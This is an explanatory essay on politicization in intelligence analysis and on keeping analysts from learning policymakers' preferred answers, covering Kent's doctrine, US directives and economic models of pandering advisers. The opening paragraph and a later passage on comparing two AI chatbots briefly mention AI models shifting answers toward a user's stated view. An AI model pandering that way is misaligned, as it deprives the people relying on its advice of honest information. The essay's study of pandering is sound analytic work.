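# Shielding intelligence analysts from policymakers' preferences

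## What analysts do and what can be withheld from them

Intelligence analysts are officials who assess foreign events using secret and open information, but do not make policy. They write for policymakers, the elected or appointed officials who do. Many governments keep some distance between the two groups so that policymakers who want a particular answer have a harder time getting it. Secrecy rules, which exist for other reasons, add to this distance, and an analyst may know little about the decision an assessment informs. Intelligence officers have long argued over whether experts give better advice when they know less about the decision. A similar question now arises for AI models that serve as advisers, because they tend to shift their answers toward the view a user has expressed, which researchers call sycophancy.

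Most of the cases scholars discuss are American, and four bodies recur in them. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers intelligence from human sources, analyzes material of every kind and conducts covert action. The Defense Intelligence Agency, a combat support agency of the Defense Department according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), supplies foreign military intelligence to policymakers and the armed forces. The Director of National Intelligence heads the intelligence community, which has eighteen member organizations according to *Members of the IC*, published by the director's office (ODNI). The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the director, combines the agencies' views into joint assessments.

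### How an assessment is made

An assessment starts with a question from a policymaker or a manager. The analyst gathers relevant information and considers how each source learned it, what motive the source has for sharing it, and whether an adversary might have planted it. The analyst then makes a judgment and states how likely it is to be correct. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets the terms for likelihood, with "likely" meaning 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" meaning 80 to 95 percent. Several layers of managers review the draft before a policymaker reads it.

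The most formal product is the estimate, a written judgment on an uncertain question that several agencies agree on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* describes how the US version is produced. A senior official, a military commander or the chair of a congressional committee requests the estimate, or the National Intelligence Council starts one itself. One of that council's senior experts, a National Intelligence Officer, writes the terms of reference, which define the questions, divide up the drafting and set a schedule. A lead drafter writes a text and the agencies comment on it. Their representatives then meet to review it line by line and assign a level of confidence to each main judgment, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*. Intelligence collectors check the sources. A board of agency heads then approves the estimate, which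 goes to whoever requested it, the president and relevant members of Congress. An agency that disagrees can record a dissent.

Agencies finished the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons in under three weeks but took seventeen months over the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program. OODA Loop, a trade publication, reports that the Council began in October 2006 to scope the questions for an estimate on terrorist threats to the United States, circulated a draft the following May, and then held several days of coordination meetings.

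In NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump* (2026), a syndicated Reuters report, officials said that the CIA stopped co-authoring the Council's assessments in 2025 and that the Council's output slowed. An ODNI official disputed the slowdown. In another version of the story, excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* (2026), one intelligence official said that the CIA had begun to co-author some assessments again.

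Because many people handle an estimate, a policymaker's preference can influence it at many points. In *The Perils of Politicization*, a 2010 chapter, Pillar, a 28-year veteran of the CIA, points out that a major assessment contains dozens of smaller judgments, most of them matters of degree, and that shifting a few of them slightly can change the whole. Managers who deal with policymakers question a draft harder when it will annoy those policymakers than when it will please them. Policymakers also affect the overall picture through the questions they choose. One who keeps asking for links between two enemies will receive a thick file on links, even if each paper in it is fair. Hiding the preferred answer from the drafter is therefore only a partial safeguard, since the managers and the other agencies may still know it.

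### What counts as politicization

Politicization means shaping an assessment, or how it is used, to serve a policy or political aim instead of the evidence. This broad definition, which is close to Pillar's, covers both a politician who publicly quotes a sound report in a misleading way and an analyst whose judgment drifts toward what the politician wants. Pillar notes that some people would use the word only for the analyst's drift.

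*Politicization and Advantage* (Warner, 2019) describes other views of where politicization begins. Richard Betts, a political scientist, thinks mild politicization can do good if it means presenting an assessment so that it engages a policymaker's concerns, but he insists that preferences must never determine the judgment. Mark Lowenthal's textbook refers to officers who "intentionally alter" intelligence to support the outcomes policymakers prefer. Warner, a government historian, warns against counting every loss of objectivity as politicization, because partisans will then accuse any assessment they dislike of it. He would limit the term to cases where leaders or analysts shade findings to support their preferences.

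The disagreement matters in practice. Pillar thinks that analysts make many of the adjustments unconsciously and would sincerely deny them. A definition that requires intent excludes these adjustments, yet hiding the preferred answer from analysts looks most promising for preventing them, since neither courage nor the threat of punishment does much about a bias that nobody notices.

In leader-driven politicization, the pressure on analysts starts with policymakers or their appointees. Pillar gives a clear example involving John McCone, whom President Kennedy had appointed to head the CIA. A few months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, McCone received a pessimistic draft estimate on Vietnam. He sent it back and told the analysts to heed the civilian and military officials who were more optimistic. The analysts revised it, but the original draft proved right, and McCone apologized to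 them.

Analyst-driven politicization starts with analysts who slant their work for or against a policy. From 1965 to 1970, CIA economists argued that North Vietnam was not shipping arms through Sihanoukville, a port in officially neutral Cambodia, even as contrary signs accumulated. They changed their view only when Cambodian officers who had overthrown the country's ruler produced proof. Warner reports that a CIA historian later interviewed participants and found that some had believed the US military wanted to extend the war into Cambodia and were determined not to give it an excuse. The historian concluded that policy preferences had reinforced existing intellectual biases.

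Warner concludes that nobody knows how common politicization by analysts is. Pillar expects it to be rarer than pressure from above, because objectivity is part of an analyst's professional self-respect. The Belfer Center memo, written in 2009, goes further and states that official investigations had never found any. That is hard to reconcile with the Sihanoukville history, so Warner's conclusion seems safer.

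An analyst panders by reporting what the reader already believes, to look competent or loyal. Pandering fits neither category neatly, because no leader has to ask for it and the analyst need not care about the policy. Lowenthal counts an officer who alters a report to get ahead among the analyst-driven cases, even though the change suits the leader's views.

A wrong assessment may come from politicization or from an honest mistake, and outsiders may be unable to tell which. In September 1962 a US estimate judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba. CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* treats this as an error by Kent, who headed the board responsible, and records that he later used it as a lesson for younger analysts. Pillar lists the same estimate as an example of politicization because, he argues, its writers knew the Kennedy administration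 would not welcome a different answer. Both readings fit the facts, and choosing between them would require knowing what the board would have written for a president with no stake in the matter. Pillar concedes that, without such knowledge, very few cases of politicization can be proved.

A policymaker who reads a sound assessment and disregards it has not politicized it. Sanger and Barnes (2019), in *On North Korea and Iran, intelligence chiefs contradict Trump*, reported on a published threat assessment that contradicted the president's case on both countries. The policy may have been unwise, but no one had changed what the analysts wrote.

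Disregard and politicization can occur within days of each other. In the opinion column *Israel-Iran war exposes danger of Trump valuing loyalty over intelligence*, retired CIA executive O'Neill (2025) recalls that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, testified in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Asked about this in June, President Trump showed disregard by answering that he did not care what she had said. Gabbard then declared that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks". O'Neill saw no new intelligence behind the change and reads it as politicization, but Gabbard said that the press had misrepresented her earlier testimony.

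### Four things to keep from an analyst

Keeping analysts at a distance from policymakers can mean different measures, and a hypothetical case helps distinguish them. Suppose a president's national security adviser wants to end aid to a foreign government she believes cannot survive. She asks analysts whether it will fall within a year. A "yes" would help her argument, since few people want to fund a regime in its last months.

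Organizational separation places the analyst under a different chain of command from the policymaker. This withholds the adviser's orders from the analyst, who may still know all about the aid and the adviser's hopes. The adviser cannot order a redraft or block the analyst's promotion. The degree of separation varies. An analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency works inside the department whose plans the analysis may undercut, while the CIA stands outside every department but still answers to the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)*, members of the council serve at the pleasure of the director who appoints them.

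With preference shielding, the analyst does not learn which answer the policymaker wants or expects. Here a go-between might ask the analyst, in neutral words, how likely the government is to fall if aid stops and how likely if it continues. The analyst can see what is at stake but cannot tell which way the adviser leans. US rules do not shield analysts in this way. ODNI's standards forbid analysts to let "the force of preference for a particular policy" influence their judgments, but they allow analysts to know the preference and require analytic offices to keep track of their customers' activities and schedules. ODNI's *National Intelligence Council* (2008), a directive on the Council's work, requires the Council's officers to stay in close contact with senior customers.

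Decision shielding hides the decision, options or operations on which the assessment bears. The analyst now receives only the question and hears nothing about aid. He assumes that aid will continue and puts the chance of collapse at 20 percent. Had he known that it might stop, he would have added that the chance would then rise to 50 percent. His report is honest but omits what the adviser most needs to know. He may still know from her speeches that she expects a collapse, so hiding the decision does not necessarily hide the preference. American estimates are partly separated from US decisions by design. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, they cover foreign developments and do not directly compare US and foreign capabilities and plans. However, that restricts the subject of the document and does not by itself prevent its drafters from knowing about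 US plans.

Need-to-know compartmentalization gives each official only the information the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit leaks and espionage, not to make analysts more truthful. For example, an analyst might read that a well-placed source thinks the army is wavering, without learning that the source is a general paid by the United States or that another US agency is secretly funding the opposition. This can make it harder for the analyst to judge the source, and when the secret is an American operation that affects the likely outcome, the rule unintentionally acts as decision shielding. The directive on the Council gives its officers access to all information related to their areas, but it doesn't guarantee the same access to analysts lower down.

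### The claim under test

These measures can be compared by their effect on informativeness, which is how much a report improves the reader's knowledge of the actual situation. Honesty alone is not a sufficient standard, since the report in the second-to-last example was honest but of little use.

This example uses invented numbers to show how pandering affects what a reader learns from a report. Of 100 governments in this kind of trouble, 30 fall within a year, so a reader with no report should put the chance of a fall at 30 percent. An honest but fallible analyst predicts a fall for 24 of those 30 and, wrongly, for 14 of the 70 that survive. When this analyst predicts a fall, the chance of one is 24 in 38, or 63 percent. When the analyst predicts survival, the chance of a fall is 6 in 62, or about 10 percent, so either prediction should change the reader's estimate substantially.

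Suppose the analyst panders to a reader who expects collapse by changing half of the "survival" verdicts, picked at random, into predictions of a fall. A predicted fall then means only a 39 percent chance of collapse (27 in 69). A predicted survival still means about a 10 percent chance, but the reader gets that answer half as often. Pandering makes the welcome answer less reliable, and the policymaker will be most inclined to act on that answer. If the analyst predicts collapse every time, the reader's estimate stays at 30 percent, where it began.

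A slant does not always do this much harm. If a reader knows that an analyst adds ten points to every probability, she can subtract them.

The argument for shielding is that an analyst who does not know which answer policymakers want cannot bend a report toward it. Pillar writes that awareness of what policymakers would like to hear "underlies politicization", however analysts become aware of it. His best example is the Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964. Analysts at the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had to judge from unclear intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers. A historian at the agency later called the question an "analytic coin toss". The Johnson administration wanted to declare that an attack had occurred, and the analysts found that one had. Later research suggests that they were wrong. Shielding would have kept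 the administration's wish from influencing the analysts' guess, though it would not have made the intercepts any clearer.

Taken literally, the claim is almost a truism, and formal models of advice state the conditions under which it holds. It is uncertain whether analysts can stay ignorant of policymakers' preferences, and what problems that ignorance would cause. By Pillar's own account, intelligence officers learn what policymakers want mostly from public statements, as any attentive citizen could. The Sihanoukville economists had a preference of their own, which hiding the White House's wishes from them would not have removed. And if shielding also keeps analysts from knowing what decision policymakers face, their analysis may be truthful but address the wrong question.

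People take three positions on these difficulties. The first, associated with Sherman Kent, holds that analysts should stand apart from policymakers because closeness erodes their judgment. The second holds that analysts should work closely with policymakers, because an analyst who doesn't know what the policymaker is deciding will write reports that nobody can use. The third holds that distance makes little difference because preferences reach analysts anyway, so protection has to come from other safeguards, such as secure jobs or making analysts answer to a legislature as well.

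## The case for separating analysts from policymakers

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, spent the Second World War in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, America's wartime intelligence agency. When the agency closed in 1945, its 1,500 researchers moved to the State Department, which soon scattered them among its regional bureaus, under the assistant secretaries who run policy for each region. Kent, by then acting director of the research office, could not accept this and resigned in mid-1946. He then wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). In *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Davis calls it probably the most influential book on American intelligence analysis. Kent ran the CIA's estimates office from 1952 to 1967, and Davis worked under him there.

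### Why Kent wanted a separate organization

Kent thought analysts should supply expert knowledge of the outside world, and that officials who understood American politics should use it to make policy. Analysts would stand behind these officials "with the book open at the right page" and point out facts they were neglecting. If asked, analysts would compare courses of action without recommending one. Their research was worthless unless it was objective, and Kent feared that analysts would lose their objectivity if they got too close to policy. By "policy" he meant both the declared policy of the United States and the "slant" or "line" that an official takes on a subject.

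Kent expected several problems if an assistant secretary managed both the policy for a region and the analysts who studied it. The assistant secretary would borrow analysts for operational work and hand them trivial questions that left no time for serious research. Research standards would slip, and analysts in different bureaus would stop coordinating their work. Kent believed good administration could fix these problems, at least in part. But he also expected analysts to skew their conclusions to fit their boss's wishes and fears, and he saw no solution to that. He argued that analysts had enough trouble avoiding unsound judgments on hard questions without worrying about which answer the boss wanted.

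This problem would be harder to manage than the others because it is harder to detect. A supervisor can notice that an analyst is drafting diplomatic cables when he should be doing research, but a slanted judgment on an uncertain question looks much like a sincere one, and the analyst may believe it. If nobody can reliably detect the slant, the remaining option is to remove the chief's power over the analyst.

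Davis adds advantages of separation that Kent's argument doesn't depend on. Analysts outside the policy staffs have time to study obscure subjects that may suddenly become important. Several departments usually compete to influence a president's decision, and an analyst who belongs to none of them can serve them all. Congress is also more likely to trust such an analyst. These advantages would remain even if analysts inside policy departments never slanted anything, because rival departments could still easily dismiss their assessments.

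### Separate organizations, constant contact

Kent wanted analysts to understand policy. "Intelligence cannot serve if it does not know the doer's mind," he wrote, and by "doer" he meant the policymaker. He thought analysts needed guidance from policymakers as any professional needs it from a client, and he called intelligence that policymakers ignore "useless". He conceded that being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close.

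Kent's compromise was to keep the two organizations separate while using "every known device" to make each familiar with the other. In the example of the adviser who wants to end aid to a foreign government, Kent would have denied her any authority over the analyst, but he would have wanted the analyst to know about the aid decision and how she was thinking about it. His doctrine therefore supports organizational separation but conflicts with both preference shielding and decision shielding.

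Kent recommended separation even though he conceded that distance was the greater danger. He argued that letting policy staffs absorb the analysts might be "too heroic a cure for both disease and patient". Distance is also the easier danger to correct. Analysts in a separate agency can reduce it with effort, whereas Kent knew of nothing that would stop analysts from slanting their work toward a chief's line.

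He expected the work to be hard, because policymakers don't naturally trust analysts, who take little responsibility for the results of their advice. He joked that the Light Brigade's intelligence officer was probably high on the list of survivors of the disastrous British cavalry charge at Balaclava in 1854.

The compromise assumes that analysts slant their work mainly because a policymaker has authority over them. If knowing what the policymaker wants is enough to make them slant it, regular contact will have the same effect, whoever they report to. Kent had little evidence on this point. He drew mostly on his own experience, and the State Department episode had changed both the analysts' chain of command and their daily contacts at the same time. Separation from the departments also doesn't protect analysts from the head of their own agency. John McCone, for example, sent back the pessimistic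 Vietnam estimate.

The political scientist Willmoore Kendall, reviewing the book in 1949, objected that even Kent's arrangement kept analysts too far from important decisions.

### Kent's later doubts

Conditions in the 1950s suited the separation of analysts from policymakers. President Eisenhower held regular meetings of the National Security Council, and officials took intelligence estimates into account when they prepared his briefing books, so policymakers had a reason to talk to analysts. For part of the decade, the CIA's head of analysis and the State Department's head of policy planning, who had studied law together, shared the drive to work. President Kennedy made decisions less formally, and analysts often delivered their work too late. The CIA also moved its offices from central Washington to suburban Virginia in the early 1960s.

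By then Kent was putting more weight on independence and less on guidance. He told a colleague that analysts who "go downtown" would become policy advocates and "serve power rather than truth". This was a stronger claim than the one in his book, because he now feared the effects of contact with policymakers even on analysts who belonged to a separate agency. In the mid-1980s experienced CIA analysts invoked Kent's name against Robert Gates, then the agency's head of analysis, who wanted them to work more closely with policymakers. They could fairly cite Kent's views from the 1960s, though in 1949 he would have agreed with much of what Gates wanted.

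After retiring, Kent lectured to analysts in the early 1970s and described failures of both kinds. Davis reconstructs the lectures from handwritten notes in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*. Kent thought warnings often failed because analysts and policymakers were too distant from each other. A warning was complete only when the policymaker had heard it, believed it and acted on it. Analysts dreaded missing a disaster, so they tended to warn too much, and policymakers, who knew this, discounted what they heard. The remedy Kent stressed most was "more talk between the two".

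Analysts and policymakers could think too much alike about what an adversary intended to do. An estimate might put the odds at three to one, but its readers soon treated it as a yes or no, and in time its writers grew attached to it too. The problem was worst when an estimate matched what policymakers already believed, because then nobody had much reason to reopen it.

Kent's best example was his own office's mistaken estimate about Soviet missiles in Cuba, which McCone doubted. Kent believed that the other intelligence agencies and the president's four most important advisers on the Soviet Union would have opposed McCone if he had pressed the point. Analysts and advisers had both reasoned from Moscow's past caution. Kent's account therefore explains the error without the fear of displeasing the White House to which Pillar attributes it. Kent was defending his own office, so his version deserves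 some suspicion. If he was right, though, the existing organizational separation did not prevent the mistake, because both groups had drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same history. Kent recommended serious argument about alternatives in such cases.

### How the doctrine became rules

Congress wrote several of these ideas into the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which it passed after the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons. Three sections deal with analysis:

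- Section 1017 makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out alternative analysis, which means testing explanations and forecasts that compete with the favored one.
- Section 1019 requires someone to ensure that finished assessments are timely, objective, "independent of political considerations", based on all available intelligence and soundly produced.
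- Section 1020 requires the director to appoint a person to whom analysts in the director's own office can bring concerns about politicization, bias or poor method. This person is the analytic ombudsman.

ODNI set out the details in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which it issued in 2007 and reissued with substantial changes in 2015. The directive has five standards. Analysts must be objective, which includes being aware of their own assumptions and considering contrary information. They must be independent of political considerations and may not shape their assessments to advocate for any audience, agenda or policy viewpoint. Their work must arrive in time to be useful, draw on all available sources of intelligence, and follow nine rules of "tradecraft", the profession's word for its working methods.

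Some of the nine rules make a slant easier to spot. ODNI's directive requires an assessment to distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments, consider plausible alternatives, and explain any change from earlier assessments. Suppose an analyst put the chance that a government would fall at 20 percent in March and at 60 percent in May. The analyst would have to explain in the May paper what new information or reasoning led to the increase, and could not cite pressure from the White House. This rule gives less protection to a first assessment, which has no earlier figure to compare it with. It also does little about an analyst who sincerely gives too much weight to a new report because it supports the conclusion policymakers want.

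Another rule requires assessments to be relevant to policymakers and to address the implications for them, including anything that affects their opportunities for action. Analysts can hardly do this without some idea of what the policymakers might do. The directive is therefore close to Kent's position in 1949, since it forbids analysts to bend to policy but requires them to understand it. It doesn't entitle them to see secret American plans, because its standard on sources concerns intelligence information and need-to-know rules still apply.

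ODNI checks compliance by evaluating hundreds of finished assessments from across the agencies. It also surveys thousands of analysts and managers confidentially each year and interviews senior readers. It must report the results to Congress. The survey is useful because analysts can report pressure that isn't visible in a finished assessment.

### What the ombudsman can and cannot do

The ombudsman can advise an analyst, arbitrate a dispute, recommend changes and open an inquiry. The 2004 law provides this service for analysts in the director's office, and Directive 203 extends it to the other agencies. Analysts in those agencies must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe those procedures won't keep the complaint confidential. The ombudsman keeps complaints confidential, with exceptions for serious misconduct and violations of law. The directive bars the ombudsman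 from holding any other position in the director's office, to protect the role's neutrality.

The directive does not let the ombudsman rewrite an assessment, overrule a manager or reinstate an analyst who has lost a job. The office's influence comes from investigating and reporting, and it can investigate senior people, as its inquiry into the 2020 election assessments showed. But the ombudsman reports to one of the director's deputies, and the pressure may come from the director. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, calls this "a complaint box held by the perpetrator". Curlee is a former CIA analyst who served on the National Security Council staff under Presidents Biden and Trump, and she is a severe critic of the second Trump administration. Her objection does not depend on that view, because the reporting line is set out in the directive.

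Curlee proposes giving the ombudsman the protections of an inspector general, including direct access to the congressional oversight committees and removal only after written notice. She notes that the director can rewrite Directive 203, and that it binds analysts but not the leaders who suppress their work. She wants Congress to put the standards into law and to require a written reason whenever leaders recall or substantially revise an assessment. These changes would make interference by leaders more visible, but would do less about the unconscious adjustments that worry Pillar, because nobody would report them.

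Directive 203 was still in force in 2026. It was on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in April, and in August ODNI's public page on the standards still described the ombudsman's role and gave June 2023 as the date of the latest approval. ODNI itself has changed more. By September 2026, it had cut its workforce by 40 percent, reorganized the National Intelligence Council, and issued updated guidance on keeping analysis rigorous when agencies use AI in their products, according to *Transparency*, ODNI's list of its actions under President Trump.

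Leaders who dislike an assessment can also use the standards against it. In August 2025 ODNI announced in a fact sheet that the director's team had found violations of tradecraft standards in a draft of *Global Trends*, a long-range forecast published every four years. ODNI accused the drafters of pushing a political agenda that "ran counter to" the president's national security priorities. The standards prohibit analysts from advocating a policy but not from reaching conclusions that are awkward for the president's priorities, and the director's own team decided which the drafters had done.

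### Britain and Australia

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which sits in the Cabinet Office, brings the heads of the intelligence agencies together with senior officials from policy departments such as the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. The staff who draft its assessments work for none of those departments, so there is some organizational separation during drafting, but much less when the committee agrees on the text. The arrangement does not attempt preference shielding or decision shielding, since some members know very well what their ministers hope to hear and what those ministers are about to decide. That knowledge should make the assessments more relevant, but it also increases the risk of the shared thinking that Kent described in the Cuban case.

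Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraq's weapons found a strong case for choosing a Joint Intelligence Committee chair who had dealt with ministers at a very senior level and was clearly beyond their influence. That person would therefore probably be in their last post. They may know exactly what ministers want, but they have no promotion to gain by obliging them. The review also recommended that the government consider strengthening the committee's assessment staff.

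Australia relies on a legal prohibition. The head of its Office of National Intelligence answers to the prime minister, but the 2018 act that established the office protects the head from direction on the content and conclusions of its assessments. This organizational separation covers only that point, and the prime minister may still ask the questions. The protection is harder to remove than an American directive because only Parliament can change it. But like the American and British rules, it doesn't stop analysts from learning which answer the government would prefer, and a prime minister whose views are well known may not need to give an instruction.

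## Why not knowing the preferred answer can make reports more truthful

The American, British and Australian rules all let analysts learn which answer a leader would prefer. Economists have explained why that knowledge could distort a report, mostly using models of advice inside firms. In some models the adviser wants to seem competent, and in others the adviser wants a different policy from the one the leader favors. Hiding the leader's preference can remove either adviser's reason to slant the report, but only under conditions that intelligence work often doesn't meet.

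### Analysts who want to look able

Professional advisers often care more about seeming well informed than about the decisions that follow from their advice (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006, *Professional Advice*). This does little harm if the client soon finds out whether the advice was right. A client who can't find out has to judge the adviser some other way, most obviously by comparing the advice with what the client already believes.

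Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that a sensible boss can produce flatterers without wanting any. The economist Robin Hanson explains the basic case in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A boss wants to estimate a number, such as the best setting for a design. The boss has only a rough estimate, but an employee who works hard can estimate it well. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own estimate. The employee can get closer by working hard on the problem, but also by finding out what the boss thinks and repeating it, which gives the boss no new information.

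Hanson concludes that such a boss should hide his opinion until the last moment. He then asks why real bosses usually do the opposite. They may want to show dominance, or they may have bosses of their own who would doubt a manager whose staff disagreed with him. Elected leaders have a simpler reason, since they can hardly win support for a policy without saying what they believe.

Latham (2012), in *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, applied this reasoning to intelligence agencies. In his model, a foreign threat is either high or low, and a president must choose a policy that fits it. An agency director sees evidence about the threat and reports it as high or low. Able directors see the truth and report it, while ordinary directors see imperfect evidence and may misreport what they see. The president then decides whether to keep the director, and prefers to keep an able one because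 the next president will need accurate reports. The director wants to stay in office and knows which way the president leans. Nobody in the model wants a false report, and the directors have no views on policy.

A simplified version shows how false reports still arise. The numbers are invented, the calculation is not Latham's, and the director cares only about how able the leader thinks he is. The threat is equally likely to be high or low. Thirty percent of directors are able. The other 70 percent are ordinary and read the evidence correctly 70 percent of the time. The leader thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the threat is high, and every director knows she thinks so.

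Suppose that all directors report what they see and that nobody ever learns the truth. The leader expects an able director to say "high" 70 percent of the time, because that is how often she thinks the threat is high. She expects an ordinary director to say it only 58 percent of the time (49 percentage points from high threats he reads correctly and 9 from low threats he misreads). She therefore treats "high" as a sign of ability, putting the chance that the director is able at 0.34 after hearing "high" and 0.23 after hearing "low." An ordinary director with evidence of a low threat can raise his standing by almost half by reporting "high."

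The leader can work this out too, so as more ordinary directors switch to "high", she learns less about ability from that answer. Switching stops helping them once she expects ordinary directors to say "high" as often as able ones do. This happens when ordinary directors misreport two in seven of their "low" readings. She then puts the chance that a director is able at 0.30 whatever he reports, so no director gains by slanting more or less.

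Reports are less accurate when the threat is low, which is not what the leader expects. They are then right 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent if every director were honest. When the threat is high, they are right 85 percent of the time instead of 79. Overall accuracy falls from 79 to 75 percent.

The leader may not notice any loss. Because she believes a high threat is more likely, she would expect the slanted reports to be right 79 percent of the time, the same as unslanted ones. The two figures match only because her confidence happens to equal the accuracy of an ordinary director's reading. A more confident leader would think the slant had improved the reports.

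Latham proves that directors misreport more often as the leader's belief grows stronger. If the leader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the threat is high, ordinary directors in this example misreport 9 in 19 of their "low" readings. When the threat is low, the leader is then told so only 56 percent of the time.

Latham's historical example is the Vietnam War. President Johnson's administration believed that American firepower must be wearing down the guerrillas, and the Defense Intelligence Agency kept its estimates of their numbers low. When Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, found captured documents that contradicted the figure for one province by a factor of ten, senior CIA officials shelved his memo. Another CIA officer, George Carver, eventually gave Johnson the higher figures, expecting this to end his promising career, but Johnson thanked him. Latham finds no evidence that the administration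 demanded reports to suit its views, but a leader's willingness to hear bad news does little good if analysts expect to be punished for delivering it.

### Hiding the leader's view, or checking the report

Now suppose the director doesn't know which way the leader leans. He thinks she is equally likely to put 70 percent on "high" or 70 percent on "low". If he reports "high", she will rate him at 0.34 if she leans toward "high" and 0.23 if she leans toward "low", for an average of 0.29. The average is the same if he reports "low", so he gains nothing by slanting his report. This alone doesn't give him a reason to be honest, but any chance that the truth will come out does, because his honest reading is more likely to be right than its opposite.

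An ordinary director would report honestly even if he knew the leader's view, provided the truth was likely enough to come out. Suppose that a defector or an allied agency sometimes reveals the true level of the threat. If a director's report proves false, his rating falls to zero, because able directors are never wrong in this example. If it proves right, his rating rises to 0.38. An ordinary director with a "low" reading would get a better rating for saying "high" if the truth stayed hidden, but he would risk being exposed. He does best to report "low" if the truth comes out more than about 41 percent of the time.

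Even infrequent checking helps. If the truth comes out one time in five, ordinary directors misreport about one in six of their "low" readings instead of two in seven. Latham proves that, in general, pandering falls as the chance of exposure rises. But more checking is needed when the leader is more opinionated. If the leader thinks "high" is 80 percent likely, the truth must come out about 53 percent of the time to keep directors fully honest.

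Shielding and checking are therefore partial substitutes, and imperfect shielding still has some value. A director who is 80 percent sure that the leader leans toward "high" will be honest if the truth comes out about 30 percent of the time. If he is 60 percent sure, he will be honest even if it comes out 12 percent of the time. But if intelligence officers learn what leaders want mainly from public statements, as Pillar reports, they will often be nearly certain, and shielding will achieve almost nothing.

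Checking analysts' judgments against outcomes has weaknesses in intelligence work. Many questions take years to resolve, by which time both the director and the leader may have left office. Other questions never resolve. If analysts warn that a foreign government will fall without aid, and the leader then continues the aid, nobody learns whether the warning was right. A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether analysts were right to call something 60 percent likely.

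In *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen reach a more pessimistic conclusion than Latham's. Even when clients judge an expert by comparing the report with what happened, the expert typically does not want to report exactly what he saw. He can credibly pass on only part of his information.

One change to the worked example shows how this can happen. Latham assumes that directors start with even odds. Suppose instead that the director and the leader both start out thinking a high threat is 80 percent likely. After an ordinary "low" reading, the director still thinks it is 63 percent likely. If the leader expects honest reports and the truth always comes out, the director does better to say "high", because he expects events to prove that answer right. That is his sincere best guess, but the leader never learns that the evidence pointed the other way. Hiding the leader's opinion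 from him would not help, since he already shares it. Kent blamed a shared expectation of this kind for the mistaken 1962 estimate on missiles in Cuba. A report that gave the director's probability, 63 percent, down from 80, would preserve much of the lost information.

Fear of exposure may also make experts vaguer. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) considers an expert who can say either "do this" or "do this only if a certain condition holds". The conditional advice is more useful if the expert is competent, but it also lets the client find out if he isn't. If he leaves the condition out, the client can't blame him, because she doesn't know which conditions matter.

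In one numerical example from Davies's paper, the client initially thinks the expert is 25 percent likely to be competent. Conditional advice leads to the right action 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for simple advice. Her confidence in him rises to 37.5 percent if the conditional advice works and drops to about 6 percent if it fails. Simple advice leaves her confidence at 25 percent. An expert who would lose his job at 6 percent and gain little at 37.5 percent will leave the condition out. By the same logic, an analyst may write that a government will "probably survive" and omit his view that it will fall if the army goes unpaid. That omission would give the policymaker less to act on, while leaving less to punish the analyst for in hindsight.

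### Other ways to keep an ambitious adviser honest

An employer can weaken the motive to pander instead of hiding the boss's opinion. Prendergast finds that firms may do best to give up incentive pay, because a worker whose pay doesn't depend on the supervisor's rating has less reason to echo the supervisor, though he also has less reason to work hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. *Yes Men in Tournaments* (2007) suggests evaluation by a committee, which reduces the influence of any one supervisor's prior opinion. These results support the view that governments can protect analysts through the terms of their employment, though such contracts may be hard to write for analysts because their predictions often go untested.

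A leader may also keep experts honest by choosing between rivals. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who hears from an expert who knows the truth and an impostor who knows nothing, and who must pick the expert. Its main application is to people who compare answers from two AI chatbots. The judge has some rough information of her own, so she can reject a claim that clearly contradicts it. If both claims fit what she knows and she chooses at random, both speakers are drawn toward moderate answers, which are more likely to seem plausible to her. If she instead favors the more extreme claim, she offsets that pull, and the expert does best by telling the truth even though he knows what she believed at the start. The impostor may still pander in some versions of the model.

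This arrangement would let a policymaker speak openly and still hear the truth from whichever agency knew it. But it depends on exactly one agency being better informed. Intelligence agencies often draw on the same sources, so two agencies can both be wrong because they read the same misleading report.

Real people may also pander less than the models predict. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment on advisers who care about their reputations, found that a large share of reports were truthful even when lying would have served the adviser better. The evaluators struggled to learn the advisers' strategies and rewarded accurate messages too heavily, as if accuracy proved honesty, which weakened the incentive to misreport. Laboratory subjects don't have careers at stake, so the experiment gives only limited reassurance about a director whom the president can fire.

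### Analysts who want a different policy

An analyst with a secure job and no interest in flattery may still slant a report to change what the policymaker does. The CIA economists who discounted arms shipments through Sihanoukville seem to have done this, at least in part. Analysts' dislike of how leaders would use their work was also at issue in the disputes over Iraq in 2002 and election interference in 2020. The standard model of this problem comes from the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982). *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) restates the model's main results.

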